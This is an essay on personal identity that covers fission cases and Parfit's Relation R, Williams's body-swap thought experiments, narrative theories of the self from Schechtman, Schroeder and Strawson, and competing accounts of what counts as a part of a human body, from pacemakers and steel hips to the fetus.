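1. Surgeons transplant your cerebrum into an empty head. The recipient has your memories and character, so on a psychological theory the recipient is you.
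2. Surgeons destroy one of your cerebral hemispheres and leave the other where it is. The patient still has enough of your mind to be you.
3. Surgeons destroy one hemisphere and transplant the other. If neither change alone would end your existence, it is hard to see why both together would.
4. Surgeons transplant both hemispheres, each into a different empty head. Two people wake up, Lefty and Righty, and each is continuous with you in just the way the survivor in the third step was.

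You can't be both of them, because then Lefty would be Righty, but there are two people in two beds. It also seems that you couldn't be only one of them, because whatever counts in favour of Lefty counts equally in favour of Righty. That leaves the answer that you are neither, although either one would have been you if the other's operation had failed.

No surgeon can perform the first step, but the second resembles a real operation in which patients with severe epilepsy lose a hemisphere and are normally still conscious afterwards. Surgeons can even remove the left hemisphere, which normally controls speech. This is good evidence that someone can have a mental life with one hemisphere. It is weaker evidence for fission, because the missing half was diseased and the other half may already have taken over some of its work. Nobody has shown that each half of one healthy adult brain could preserve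 most of the same memories and character.

Split-brain patients come closer to having two minds. Surgeons have cut their corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres. In Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga's experiments, a picture appears briefly on the left of the screen, so that only the right hemisphere receives it. The patient reports seeing nothing, but the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picks out the matching object. Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that no whole number of minds fits what these patients do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kathleen Wilkes and Peter van Inwagen doubt that the surgery leaves two people in one organism.

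The evidence makes it a serious possibility that a split-brain patient has two streams of consciousness, but the patient still has one brainstem and one body, and usually behaves like one person outside the laboratory. The evidence does not show that one person can have two complete successors, so fission remains an imagined case. The argument only requires fission to be possible in principle, though. Anyone who thinks that copying preserves a person faces the same problem without surgery, because a Teletransporter could build two replicas.

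### Three responses to fission

The most common response, found in Parfit's criterion, is that continuity preserves a person only if it doesn't branch. On this view, neither Lefty nor Righty is you, and you cease to exist when the surgeons divide your cerebrum. The rule isn't circular, because we can count the people in the two beds without knowing what makes anyone persist.

The rule that you survive only if your mind continues in exactly one person has odd results. You would survive if surgeons transplanted one hemisphere of your brain and destroyed the other, but not if they transplanted each into a different body. Leaving one hemisphere in your head and transplanting the other would also end your existence. If copying a brain's contents counts as continuity, someone could end your existence by making a copy, without touching you. In each case, something that would normally keep you alive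 fails to do so because of what happens elsewhere, and the rule doesn't explain why that should matter.

David Lewis keeps the link between continuity and survival by arguing that there were already two people in your chair before the surgery, although neither could have noticed. On his view, a person is made up of temporal parts, as a football match is made up of two halves. Lefty and Righty are two people who share all their temporal parts until the surgery and none afterwards. Locke says at the start of the same chapter of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that two things cannot have "one beginning". Lewis has to reject this rule, at least for people who will later divide.

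The view depends on the case for temporal parts. In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, Lewis (1983) argues that a short-lived thing just like a person could appear from nowhere and vanish a moment later. Another could follow it, starting where the first left off. A whole world could consist of such brief things and match ours in its qualities at every point and in all its causal relations. Lewis says that nothing else could distinguish that world from ours, so ours is also such a world, and the brief things are parts of the people who last. The claim that nothing else could distinguish the two worlds is the step most open to doubt. Someone who believes that a person is wholly present at every moment will say that the worlds differ because only ours contains such people. Lewis did not expect doubters to accept all his premises.

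Parfit objects to Lewis with a case in which Lefty dies soon after the operation and Righty lives for decades. Lefty wanted to survive before the surgery, and Righty's survival does not satisfy that desire. Lewis replies that Lefty and Righty shared a brain and every thought in it at that time, so the thought "let me survive" could not have been about Lefty alone. The closest thing they could both want was "let at least one of us survive", and they got that. Lewis compares this with an insurance scheme from a novel by Justin Leiber, in which a company regularly records your mind and plays the latest recording into a new body if you die. He thinks that if you would be fairly satisfied with that policy, your desire to survive is mostly the weaker desire that at least one of you survive.

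The reply works against Parfit only by conceding that before fission nobody can have the ordinary wish to go on living, or at least nobody can have it satisfied. It also has the strange consequence that, even if you don't expect to divide, the number of people in your chair now depends on what surgeons do next year. Ted Sider, in *All the World's a Stage*, avoids the double counting by identifying each of us with a brief stage instead of the whole series. There is then one person before the operation, who will be Lefty and will also be Righty in the sense of being suitably related to later stages of each. The drawback is that, strictly speaking, one person begins reading a sentence and another finishes it.

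Parfit's own response is that you would not survive, but that this is not bad. If only Lefty woke up, your relation to Lefty would contain everything you want from survival. It would still contain all of this if Righty also woke up in another room, but then you would not be Lefty. So what you want from survival can't be identity. Parfit argues that what matters is Relation R, which is psychological connectedness, continuity, or both, with any cause.

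One way to test the argument is to imagine that the surgeons about to transplant both halves offer to destroy one so that you will continue to exist. Hardly anyone would have a reason to accept. This strongly supports Parfit's conclusion if the no-branching rule is true, but anyone who rejects the rule can reject the conclusion. Lewis, for example, says that fission satisfies the wish to survive, so it does not separate identity from what matters in survival.

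Parfit's view is harder to accept in another of his stories. A new scanner copies the traveller without destroying him, but it damages his heart. He will die within days, while his replica will live on for forty years. The replica promises to look after his wife and children and finish his book. Parfit argues that dying in this way is about as good as ordinary survival. Most people in the traveller's position would be terrified, and the few days in which he and his replica are both alive seem too small a difference to explain why. Either their fear is a mistake, as Parfit believes, or something besides Relation R matters to them.

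### One operation described twice

Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, uses fear to challenge psychological theories more directly. In his first description, two men, A and B, are about to enter a machine. When they come out, the person with A's body will have B's memories and character, and vice versa. The experimenter announces that one of the two people who come out will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured, and asks each man to choose, selfishly, who gets which.

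Suppose A asks for the money to go to the man with B's body, B asks for the opposite, and the experimenter does what B wants. The man with B's body, who remembers being A, complains that he made his choice to avoid this pain. The man with A's body is delighted that he chose so well. Or suppose A entered the machine hoping to lose his anxiety, and B hoping to lose some terrible memories. Afterward, the man with B's body still has the anxiety, and the man with A's body still has the memories. These outcomes make it natural to say that A and B have exchanged bodies.

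In the second description, a captor tells you that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that before the torture you will forget everything you now remember. Then he says that you will also have false memories, and finally that he will copy them from another living person's brain, so they will fit that person's life. None of this gives you a reason to stop fearing the pain. Yet what he describes is one half of the operation that A and B went through.

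To find where the descriptions part company, Williams sets out six versions of what might happen to A before the torture:

1. A loses all his memories.
2. A's character changes as well.
3. A also acquires false memories that fit nobody's life.
4. The new character and memories fit B.
5. They come from B's brain, which the process leaves unchanged.
6. B also receives A's memories and character.

A clearly has reason to fear the pain in the first version. Each later version adds something that seems irrelevant to whether he will feel it, and the sixth and last adds only something that happens to B. Williams argues that if A should be afraid in the fifth version, he should also be afraid in the sixth, even though the sixth is the exchange of bodies. The same reasoning counts against the no-branching rule, which also makes a person's survival depend on what happens to someone else.

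A psychological theorist can say that A no longer exists in the fifth version, and that his survival becomes a borderline case somewhere before it. Williams asks what A should then feel. If A knew that he or one of four others would be hurt, he could hope it would be someone else. But he can't half-expect a pain that will be neither definitely his nor definitely someone else's. Deciding by convention whether he survives, as lawyers might decide who owns a damaged ship, seems to help him even less in knowing whether to be afraid.

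Parfit answers with a series that changes the body and keeps the mind the same. Surgeons replace one per cent of your cells with exact duplicates, then ten per cent, then half, and in the last case all of them. If no small increase can end your existence, you survive the last case too, and physical continuity is unnecessary. The step-by-step method therefore supports both sides, and it leads to absurdity when Parfit varies mind and body together. This greatly weakens Williams's series, but the fear it began with remains, because it is very hard to believe that losing your memories halfway through a torture would end the pain for you.

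Williams himself was not sure what to conclude. He suggested that A, choosing selfishly, should perhaps let the man with B's body have the pain, but added that this would be risky. His cases also can't decide between the two physical answers, that A goes where his brain goes and that A is an animal, because A's brain stays in A's skull throughout. If the fear is a good guide, it supports both views equally, and only a transplant like Joe's could separate them.

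## Does the story of a life settle who someone is?

Theories about bodies and theories about minds both try to settle whether the woman in the hospital bed was the driver. They don't explain what Ruth's sister meant when she called Ruth a different person. Marya Schechtman argues in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) that philosophers have neglected this sense of identity, and that the neglect has also spoiled their work on persistence. Someone with amnesia and a confused teenager can both ask "Who am I?" and mean different things. Schechtman calls the amnesiac's question the reidentification question, which is her name for the persistence question. The teenager is asking what she calls the characterization question, about which beliefs, values and actions are truly theirs.

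The characterization question covers single acts as well as lasting traits. When Ruth acts under hypnosis or in a fit of rage, she is still the one acting, but the act seems less her own than what she does when she is "herself". This kind of ownership comes in degrees, unlike numerical identity.

Philosophers usually assume that four practical matters depend on numerical identity. Metapsychology's review of *The Constitution of Selves* lists them as survival, moral responsibility, self-interested concern and compensation. We blame Ruth, for example, only for what she did, and she dreads her own operation differently from anyone else's. If she works extra shifts in June, her employer can compensate her with time off in July, but not by giving the time off to her sister. Schechtman argues that all four matters belong with characterization instead.

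Schechtman explains her reasons in *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, an interview on netn.fi. Psychological continuity guarantees only that a mind changes gradually, which seems too weak to explain why Ruth should answer for what the driver did. Parfit accepts that it may be too weak, and concludes that our practices may have no real basis. Schechtman thinks they do have a basis, but that continuity is too weak to provide it.

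This is more convincing for responsibility than for survival. If the driver died in the crash, the patient's values can't make it true that the driver survived. Even to blame Ruth, we first have to know that she was the one speeding and not her sister. Only then does it matter whether she was acting like herself.

### A story that has to pass two tests

Schechtman answers the characterization question with the narrative self-constitution view, which holds that people make themselves who they are by forming an autobiographical story and living by it. They don't have to write the story down or recite it. They mostly keep track of it without noticing, and it affects how they experience what happens to them. For example, Schechtman says that she answered an interviewer's questions as a philosopher at a certain stage of her career, and that this background shaped what she wrote.

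She has no strict definition of a narrative, but she explains how it differs from a chain of mental links. Every link in a chain counts in the same way, and the chain could go on forever, whereas an event in a story gets its meaning from the whole. Stopping for coffee on the way to work is trivial, unless that is where someone meets their future partner. Following a story also means taking several points of view at once, as people do when they consider a decision both as they see it now and as they will see it in ten years.

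A life story has to pass two tests before it can settle who someone is. Under the articulation test, the person must be able to explain parts of the story when asked, such as why they did something or feel as they do. Under the reality test, the story must fit the basic facts and the person must be open to correcting it, so a man does not become Napoleon by sincerely believing that he is.

*Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy* (Mackenzie and Poltera, 2010) discusses Elyn Saks, a law professor who wrote a memoir of her schizophrenia. During psychotic episodes, Saks sometimes believed that she had killed thousands of people with her thoughts. That story fails the reality test, so it doesn't make her a murderer. It probably does badly on the articulation test too, because Saks describes episodes in which her thoughts, feelings and perceptions no longer fit together, which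 would make it hard for her to explain herself. But Mackenzie and Poltera distinguish the content of a delusion from the fact that someone has it. Saks killed nobody, but she does have schizophrenia, and her story became accurate only when she accepted this. The story she tells in her memoir, which includes the illness, passes both tests.

Schechtman's own, more ordinary example is a man who is hostile to his brother but has never noticed it. His behaviour shows the hostility plainly, so a story that includes it fits the facts, but he can't explain it because he doesn't know it is there. Schechtman concludes that the hostility is part of who he is, but less so than the things he can explain. Mackenzie and Poltera object that this confuses identity with autonomy. The man can't reflect on his hostility or try to change it, but it may still be central to who he is. They seem to be right, since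 his brother may well understand this side of him better than he does.

Plantikow (2008), in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, objects that Schechtman's view treats reality as self-evident and excludes many people with psychiatric disabilities from full personhood. Schechtman wrote that delusions "interfere with personhood and diminish it". Saks earned degrees from Oxford and Yale while in and out of psychiatric hospitals, and a theory that makes her less of a person is mistaken somewhere. Mackenzie and Poltera keep the requirement that a life story fit reality but ask for much less coherence. They accept a fragmented story if it helps someone make sense of their experience, including the illness, and restores their sense of acting for their own reasons.

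### The Russian and his inheritance

In Parfit's Nineteenth Century Russian example, a young socialist will inherit vast estates and fears that wealth will corrupt him. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as somebody else.

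In Parfit's example, a young Russian plans to give away land he will inherit, and his wife promises to hold him to the plan even if he later loses his ideals and asks her to release him. If he does, a continuity theorist will say that he is the same man, because he remembers the promise and his mind has changed by small steps. Schechtman argued in 2004 that this leaves something out. In Parfit's version, wealth makes the Russian greedy and his old ideals mean nothing to him. He might instead find out that his comrades are corrupt, or decide that he was well-meaning but naive. He would still give up the plan, but with some sympathy for the ideals behind it. Schechtman calls this sympathy "empathic access". She thinks a man who has it has developed, while the greedy man has lost part of himself, although both remember the past equally well.

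Simon Beck defends the continuity theory. He notes in *Going Narrative* that the story doesn't force anyone to say that the Russian is gone, and Parfit says only that the Russian's wife "might plausibly" feel bound by her promise. Beck also doubts that a close connection with one's past requires sympathy for it. He cringes at what he did at sixteen. He wouldn't be embarrassed unless he saw those actions as his own, yet he has no sympathy for the values behind them.

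Schechtman also imagines that the Russian loses all his memories but is left with an inexplicable desire to give money to the peasants. She thinks continuity theorists must count this desire as a link with his past. Beck replies that a link requires a cause, and that a desire isn't connected to an earlier one merely by resembling it. A continuity theorist can therefore say that the greedy landowner survives and the amnesiac doesn't. Beck adds that Parfit should never have used the example, because it suggests a loss of self when, on his theory, there is none.

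Beck has the better case about persistence. The wife's problem arises only because the landowner is her husband, since she could turn a stranger away. She has to decide whether his earlier ideals or his present wishes better represent him, and she can't settle that by counting mental links. Beck treats the two theories as rival accounts of what makes someone the same person over time, but here both can be useful if they answer different questions.

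### The protagonist of the best story

In *Narrative and Personal Identity* (2022), Mark Schroeder tries to answer both questions with one theory. He proposes that you are the protagonist in the best story of your life. People extend through space and time, and Schroeder says they also extend "in quality", meaning that some traits and actions belong to them directly and others only to their bodies. He argues that if narrative settles which qualities are ours, it should also settle where and when we are.

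Schroeder admires Locke for drawing all of a person's boundaries from one account of what a person is, but thinks the account puts them in the wrong places. If you consist of connected conscious experiences, and these are in your brain, then your hands belong to you only as a frame belongs to a painting. Your kindness isn't directly yours either, because being kind doesn't feel like anything. But a sudden, unwelcome thought of jumping off a balcony is fully yours.

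Schroeder replaces consciousness with the distinction between a protagonist and a predicament. A rival for a promotion is part of your predicament, and so is an addiction, even though it is inside you. Nobody's telling of the story settles which is which, because people change their minds about their own lives and communities misjudge their members. Asking what story you would tell under ideal conditions doesn't help, because we would first have to know which of your tellings are truly yours and which come from indoctrination or drugs. So the best story must be there for people to discover. Schroeder compares it to Eagle Rock, a rock formation in Los Angeles that looks like an eagle whether or not anyone sees it.

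On this theory, the skin does not mark the edge of a person. A prosthetic hand can literally be part of one person, while the same model is not, or not yet, part of another. A uterus may be part of a woman who has eagerly raised twelve children, but for someone who experiences it as alien, it may be part of their body without being part of them. Schroeder also says that a person can extend into a supportive family. Ruth's steel hip could be part of her if she leads an active life with it, but if it mostly keeps her at home in pain, it would instead be something she has to contend with.

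The step from qualities to parts is doubtful. Schroeder counts a strained hamstring as part of an athlete's predicament. But the athlete runs on that hamstring when it is healthy, so she would apparently lose a part whenever she pulled a muscle and regain it when she recovered. It is more natural to say that the muscle is part of her throughout and only the strain is an obstacle. Her spleen is also a problem, since it may never matter to any story about her. In *Space, Time, and Quality*, Schechtman (2022) objects that Schroeder puts too much weight on agency and has too poor a picture of having a body. The spleen supports Schechtman's objection, because it helps keep the athlete alive without being involved in anything she decides.

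Schroeder describes two ways to apply the theory to time. On the book model, another theory answers the persistence question. It settles which life is yours, much as a book's binding settles which text we are reading, and we then look for the best interpretation of that life. On the Eagle Rock theory, which Schroeder prefers, the best interpretation also settles where the life begins and ends. He doesn't fully defend this view, though he points out that audiences of science fiction readily infer who has survived a teleportation or a fission. But Williams's two descriptions of one operation show how easily the telling can change the verdict. The theory also needs an account of what makes one story better than all the others, which Schroeder says he has not yet given.

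### Living without a story

Galen Strawson reports that he has no story of the kind these theories describe. In *Against Narrativity*, he rejects both the claim that people normally experience their lives as stories and the claim that they need to do so to live well. By "self" he means an inner mental presence, not the whole human being. He calls people Diachronic if they feel that this self was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future, and Episodic if they don't.

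Strawson is Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush towards him, but he does not feel that it happened to the self he is now. He knows he is the same human being who fell, and accepts that his past has special moral relevance for him. Yet he has "absolutely no sense of my life as a narrative".

Strawson's report is believable, and one such person is enough to refute the claim that everyone experiences life as a story. It is a weaker objection to Schechtman's view, which allows a person's story to be mostly implicit. In a 2007 reply, she distinguished two kinds of narrative. The weaker kind, which is all that being a person requires, involves recognising that you continue over time and that your past affects what you now owe and deserve. The stronger kind also requires you to identify emotionally with your past. Strawson has the weaker kind, which he could have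 without ever thinking of his life as a story.

The weaker claim risks becoming trivial. Some people say that even making coffee is a narrative, because it involves planning ahead and doing things in order, and Strawson replies that narrative in this sense is not worth arguing about. Keeping track of promises and debts for decades is harder than making coffee, but memory and planning seem to explain it well enough, and it isn't clear what the word "story" adds.

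Mackenzie and Poltera argue that a truly Episodic life would be like Saks's psychotic episodes, in which she lost nearly all sense of past and future. But Strawson remembers his past, makes plans and knows that he is a continuing human being. Saks's suffering shows how badly people need these abilities, but someone can have them without seeing life as a story. Lukić (2024) also denies that the Episodic outlook is a real alternative to narrative identity, but allows a very small number of exceptions. Even a few exceptions would refute the claim that nobody can be a person without a narrative.

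### Infants, dementia and stories that come too late

Infants have no autobiographical story, even an implicit one, and severe dementia can take away a person's story. If someone's existence depended on having a story, a new being would appear when a child learned to keep track of her life, and that being would vanish as dementia advanced.

In *Narrative and Persistence*, Olson and Witt argue that narrative accounts of persistence have trouble with the beginning and end of life, lead to contradictions and involve a kind of backwards causation. For example, suppose Ruth thinks of her life at twenty as starting at birth, but at forty she sees an old ultrasound picture and adds the fetus to her story. If both stories settle when she began, she both was and wasn't a fetus. If only the later one counts, a change of mind at forty settles whether she existed before she was born.

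The reality test doesn't solve the problem. To check whether Ruth's story about the fetus fits the facts, we would already have to know whether the fetus was Ruth. The story could then describe her persistence but not explain it. Butler made a similar complaint about memory. Schroeder avoids the contradiction, because the best story doesn't change when Ruth changes her mind. But the Eagle Rock theory may still let later events settle whether someone existed earlier. It is hard to see how they could do this, though they can change how we should describe the past, as when a shot turns out to have been the first of a war.

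Schechtman now agrees that her 1996 view can't explain our literal persistence. In Marshall's interview, *The Constitution of Selves, Locke and the Person Led View*, she keeps it as an account of responsible agents but offers her "person life" view to explain how people persist. On this view, a person lasts as long as a life of the kind people lead within a culture. Such a life has biological, psychological and social sides that support one another. It can continue when one side fails, as a body can survive the loss of an organ, so no single relation is always necessary.

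A baby leads this kind of life before she can reason, because her parents name her, sing to her and treat her as someone who will grow up. Someone with severe dementia, or even in a vegetative state, still leads it in a reduced form, because relatives continue to care about that particular person and make decisions for them. On this view, Joe could also wake up in Chuck's body, since his family and friends would probably transfer their relationships to whoever had his mind.

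Schechtman also has to explain how one relation can justify such different attitudes. We blame forty-year-olds for what they did at thirty, but we don't blame three-year-olds for what they did at one. She replies that people can be responsible agents over their lives as a whole without being responsible at every age, just as a story can be suspenseful without being suspenseful on every page.

Critics may suspect that this leaves a person's survival up to other people. Schechtman answers that our practices develop in response to facts, so a family can't end a daughter's existence by shunning her when she marries outside their faith. The answer works for clear cases like this one. But if Joe's wife went home with the man in Chuck's body while Joe's parents stayed beside the living body he left behind, some relationships would support identifying Joe with the man and others with the body, and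 Schechtman's view gives no way to decide between them.

Animalists will object that Schechtman's view puts a person and an organism in the same place. Schechtman replies that an organism, considered only as a set of internal processes, is an abstraction from a whole human life. Babies need people to touch and talk to them for their brains to develop well, and sanitation and vaccines affect how bodies fight disease. But needing something doesn't make it part of what you are. We can say what a fish is without including the water it needs to live.

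The person life view also gives stories a smaller role, since people no longer need a story of their own to exist. They do need one to be what Schechtman calls a moral self, who can answer for what they do. She told netn.fi that she goes back and forth on whether a life's unity is specifically narrative or could be compared just as well to that of a sonata.

### Persons and the characters in their stories

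In *The Metaphysics of the Narrative Self*, Michael Rea (2022) separates people from their stories. He uses "identity" for the content of a story about someone, whether they or other people tell it, and "self" for the character in it. One person can therefore have several selves, as Superman has a public self called Clark Kent. These selves depend on stories, but the person who thinks and acts is not one of the characters. This view doesn't use stories to explain persistence, so Olson and Witt's problems about when people begin and end don't arise for it.

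Rea also has to say which character is the true self, since people deceive themselves. He imagines an alcoholic called Frank who thinks his drinking is under control. Frank's own story still includes missed deadlines, gaps in his memory and odd looks from colleagues. A perceptive reader of that story would see that he is an alcoholic, and Rea identifies Frank's true self with the character such a reader would find.

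This works only if the story includes the evidence. Rea's other example is Fred, a psychiatric patient who believes in full historical detail that he is Napoleon. Rea denies that Fred's true self could be Napoleon, but accepts that a love of France, a desire for conquest and perhaps even being a great conqueror may be part of who Fred really is. He also accepts that if Frank's delusion were complete enough, being an alcoholic might not be part of who Frank really is. Schechtman's reality test gives better answers. Fred may really love France, but he is not a conqueror, and Frank's friends would still be right about his drinking. Rea leaves a full account of how persons relate to their selves for another occasion.

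## What makes something part of a human body?

On Schroeder's theory, Ruth's steel hip is part of her if it helps her lead an active life. Other philosophers look only at what the hip does in her body, or at whether it takes part in her biological life.

Something can be inside a human body without being part of it. *Individuating Part-Whole Relations in the Biological World* (Kaiser 2018) gives the example of a cotton ball that a doctor leaves in a patient's stomach during surgery. Few people would say that the patient has gained a part. In one sense, though, the cotton ball is not inside her. *Were You a Part of Your Mother?* (Kingma) describes the body as a doughnut whose surface is the skin and the lining of the digestive tract, so the contents of the stomach are in the hole. But a swab left between two organs or a splinter under the skin would be inside the doughnut itself, and few people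 would call either one a part of the body.

The answer also depends on which whole we have in mind. A lichen consists of a fungus with green algae living inside it. Kaiser notes that biologists treat the algae as parts of the lichen but not of the fungus. Similarly, gut bacteria might be parts of a community of human cells and microbes without being parts of the human animal.

### Taking part in a life

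Van Inwagen holds that particles make up a larger object only when their activity amounts to a life. This implies that something is a proper part of an organism (a part other than the whole organism) if and only if it is caught up in that organism's life. Someone can accept this about organisms and still believe in tables and rocks. Francescotti (2025), in *Bodies and Their Parts*, uses "Life Account" for the more modest view that something is part of an organism's body if and only if it is caught up in the organism's life processes.

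Eric Olson and David Hershenov use this test to exclude pacemakers and steel hips. A steel hip doesn't grow, heal, form scars or take nutrients from the blood. In Olson's view, it is no more part of the body than a dialysis machine is part of the patient attached to it. A donated kidney does all these things, so it passes the test.

Francescotti objects that the test is too strict because a body can include clumps of dead cells that play no role in its metabolism. Some dead tissue, such as the outer layer of skin, does serve the organism's life, but not all of it does. A corpse also seems to have hands and feet, although it has no life for them to take part in. Olson can ignore this second point because he doubts that there are corpses. Animalists who think that a dead animal still exists need some other account of its parts.

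### Contributing to what the whole does

Kaiser looks at what a part contributes to the whole. Her account covers biological objects of all sizes, from proteins to populations, and has two conditions:

1. If the whole has a natural boundary, the part is inside that boundary or in it.
2. The part engages in a process that makes a necessary contribution to some condition that is minimally sufficient for one of the whole's characteristic behaviours.

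A natural boundary is a real barrier, such as skin or a cell membrane, that lets some things through and keeps others out. Characteristic behaviours are what a thing does in most of the settings where it naturally occurs. For people, these include surviving, reproducing, reasoning and cooperating.

A condition is minimally sufficient for a behaviour if it is enough to produce that behaviour but would not be enough with anything removed. This definition allows for redundant parts. Ruth could survive with either kidney alone, so neither is necessary for her survival. But the left kidney's filtering belongs to a set of processes that would be enough to keep her alive, and would not be enough without it. The right kidney's filtering belongs to another such set, so both kidneys are parts of her body.

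Kaiser counts harmless *E. coli* bacteria as parts of the human gut because they make vitamin K2 and keep dangerous bacteria from settling there. If the parts of an organ are also parts of the body, these bacteria are parts of the human body too.

Kaiser agrees that we ordinarily count the appendix as part of the body, but if it does nothing for our characteristic behaviours, it fails her second condition. Weakening the condition enough to admit the appendix would also admit the cotton ball. Requiring parts to share the body's origin or genes would admit the appendix and exclude the cotton ball, but it would also exclude the bacteria. She concludes that no single set of conditions can handle all the hard cases. Her account is therefore most reliable for parts that have a function.

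### Working for the sake of the whole

Hilary Yancey follows Aristotle in defining body parts by their purpose. On her account, something is part of a human being's body if and only if it functions in the right way for the sake of that person, meaning that its functioning aims at the flourishing of that person's biological life. The part need not consist of human cells, so an artificial limb or an organ from another species can qualify. Her dissertation, *Is that my heart?*, also accepts at least some artificial organs.

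Purpose can distinguish cases that contribution alone does not. Kaiser allows that a virus may be part of an infected cell, because infected cells characteristically make and release viruses. A virus in a person's lungs does nothing for that person's sake, so Yancey's condition excludes it. Yancey also argues that body parts can have social functions, and that a part that seems to do nothing may be performing one. By that reasoning, a glass eye could be a body part because of what it does when its wearer meets other people.

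*Immaterial body parts* (Pruss 2017) raises an objection to accounts of this kind. Suppose an angel moved someone's blood around in response to signals from the brainstem. If an artificial heart is a body part because it does a heart's job, the angel should be one too. But body parts have to be material, so Pruss suggests that perhaps no artificial heart is a body part. The simplest answer is to require a part to be material as well as useful. A dialysis machine is a more practical problem, since it is material and cleans the blood to keep the patient alive. To exclude it, the account must rely on the phrase "in the right way" or add a condition about location.

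### Three conditions and the cases behind them

Francescotti starts from Kaiser's account and removes the word "characteristic". He imagines a rare virus infecting a cell that dies an instant later. He thinks the virus was briefly part of the cell because it briefly changed what the cell did, although nothing that happens for an instant is characteristic of the cell. He also replaces behaviours with properties, so that an idle part can qualify through what it enables the body to do.

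His first attempt requires a part to be within the body's spatial boundary and to be involved in the body's having at least one of its properties. By "involved" he means that having the property partly consists in the part's being there, and is not just caused by it. The location condition excludes things like a boulder three metres away from you. Your body has the property of being three metres from a boulder, and having that property partly consists in the boulder's being there.

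The two conditions exclude the boulder but not the cotton ball, because the patient's body has the property of containing a cotton ball, and the cotton ball is involved in its having that property. So Francescotti changes the second condition to require that a part be involved in what the body itself contributes to having the property. The stomach is involved in the body's contribution to digestion, but he says the cotton ball isn't involved in anything the body contributes.

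One more case gets through. Consider the stomach and the cotton ball together as a single object. It is inside the body, and it is involved in digestion because the stomach is. To exclude it, Francescotti adds a condition about combinations. The full account says that something is part of a body at a given time if and only if, at that time:

1. It is within the body's spatial boundary.
2. It is involved in the body's own contribution to having at least one of the body's properties.
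3. If it is a combination of things, each of them meets the second condition.

A working pacemaker passes the test because its activity is part of the circulation of the blood. A steel hip passes because its movement is likewise part of walking. The appendix passes even if it has no function, because it contributes to the body's mass, and it would still pass if its blood supply stopped and all its cells died.

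### Is the account circular?

The second condition distinguishes what a body contributes from what its contents contribute. It may seem that we can't draw this distinction until we know which things are parts of the body and which are only contents.

Francescotti replies by imagining an opponent who accepts that a pacemaker is involved in the body's contribution to circulation but denies that it is a part, because it has no metabolism. He thinks this opponent is mistaken but not confused. If the position makes sense, meeting the second condition can't simply mean being a part. He adds that he is offering conditions that something must in fact meet to be a part, not a definition of the word.

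This answers the charge that the account is true by definition, but it doesn't show that we can apply the second condition without already knowing which things are parts. Francescotti observes that nobody subtracts the weight of a pacemaker when weighing its owner, and thinks this suggests that the pacemaker is a part. But nobody subtracts the weight of a cotton ball either. He says that the cotton ball adds nothing to the body's own mass, while the appendix does. If the appendix does nothing except weigh a few grams, the only obvious difference between the two is that the appendix is a part.

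The condition is also not enough by itself for things that perform a function, where it should be more useful. Chickens swallow stones that grind up food in the gizzard, a muscular part of the stomach. Francescotti thinks these stones are not parts of the chicken. Yet they seem to be as much involved in the chicken's digestion as a steel hip is in walking, and his three conditions don't explain why the hip counts as a body part and the stones don't.

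His first condition has a similar difficulty at the body's edges. Kaiser worries that if a boundary is whatever surface encloses all of a thing's parts, we must know the parts before we can find the boundary. Francescotti answers that we can see that a splinter is inside a body without deciding whether it is a part. That works for splinters but not for an artificial leg, because whether the body's boundary runs around the leg or stops at the stump seems to depend on whether the leg is a part.

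### Six cases compared

The accounts agree about only one of these six cases. Kaiser restricts her account to biological objects, so her verdicts on the two devices assume that we can extend it to them. Where the table says "probably", the verdict is inferred from the account's conditions.

| Object | Life Account | Kaiser | Yancey | Francescotti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working pacemaker | No | Probably, if extended to devices | Probably | Yes |
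| Steel hip | No | Probably, if extended to devices | Probably | Yes |
| Appendix | Yes | Only if it does something useful | Probably, if it has a function | Yes |
| Clump of dead cells | No, if it plays no role in life | Probably not, unless it does something useful | Probably not, unless it has a function | Yes |
| Helpful gut bacteria | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Swallowed cotton ball | No | No | No | No |

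The Life Account and the other accounts give different verdicts on the pacemaker and the artificial hip because the Life Account's test is how a thing keeps itself going, while the others' is what it does for the body. Olson's comparison with a dialysis machine doesn't decide between them, because the machine stands beside the bed, and an account with a condition about location can reject it and still accept a pacemaker. The case for the pacemaker is better than the case for the hip, because the heartbeat depends from moment to moment on what the pacemaker does. But a natural hip joint, like an artificial one, contributes to walking mainly by being strong and the right shape, so anyone who accepts the pacemaker because of what it does has little reason to reject the artificial hip.

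The appendix and the dead cells are test cases for whether a body part has to be useful. Some researchers now think the appendix shelters bacteria, which would support Kaiser and Yancey's view. But as Francescotti points out, the appendix would be part of us even if those researchers were wrong. This is a good reason to think a part does not have to be useful, even if we reject his explanation in terms of mass.

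Gut bacteria help keep us alive, but they also have lives of their own. That alone doesn't exclude them on the Life Account, because van Inwagen believes our cells are both organisms and parts of us. For Yancey, the question is whether the bacteria work for our sake or only for their own. For Francescotti, it is whether they are more like the pacemaker or the stones in the gizzard. The doughnut-shaped boundary is a further complication, because it puts the bacteria in the same hole as the cotton ball. Kingma notes that some biologists and philosophers regard the whole community of host and microbes as the organism, which would make the bacteria parts of it.

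### Tenant or part?

According to Kingma, most philosophers assume without argument that a fetus is inside the pregnant organism but not part of it. Barry Smith and Berit Brogaard compare it to a tub of yogurt in a refrigerator. On this view, birth only changes the fetus's surroundings. Kingma defends the opposing view that the fetus is part of the pregnant organism until birth. Her claim is about organisms, and she stresses that no moral conclusion follows from it alone. Something could be part of another organism and still be an organism, or a person, in its own right.

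Defenders of the tenant view sometimes say that no human being can be part of another. Philosophers accept similar rules, such as Katherine Hawley's remark that "no cat is a proper part of a cat". This rule lets us avoid counting the cat on the mat, minus a few hairs, as a second cat. But Hawley wasn't thinking of pregnancy. If the cat is pregnant, we may want to say that there are two cats on the mat. We can't use the rule to show that neither is part of the other unless we have already decided that it applies to pregnant cats.

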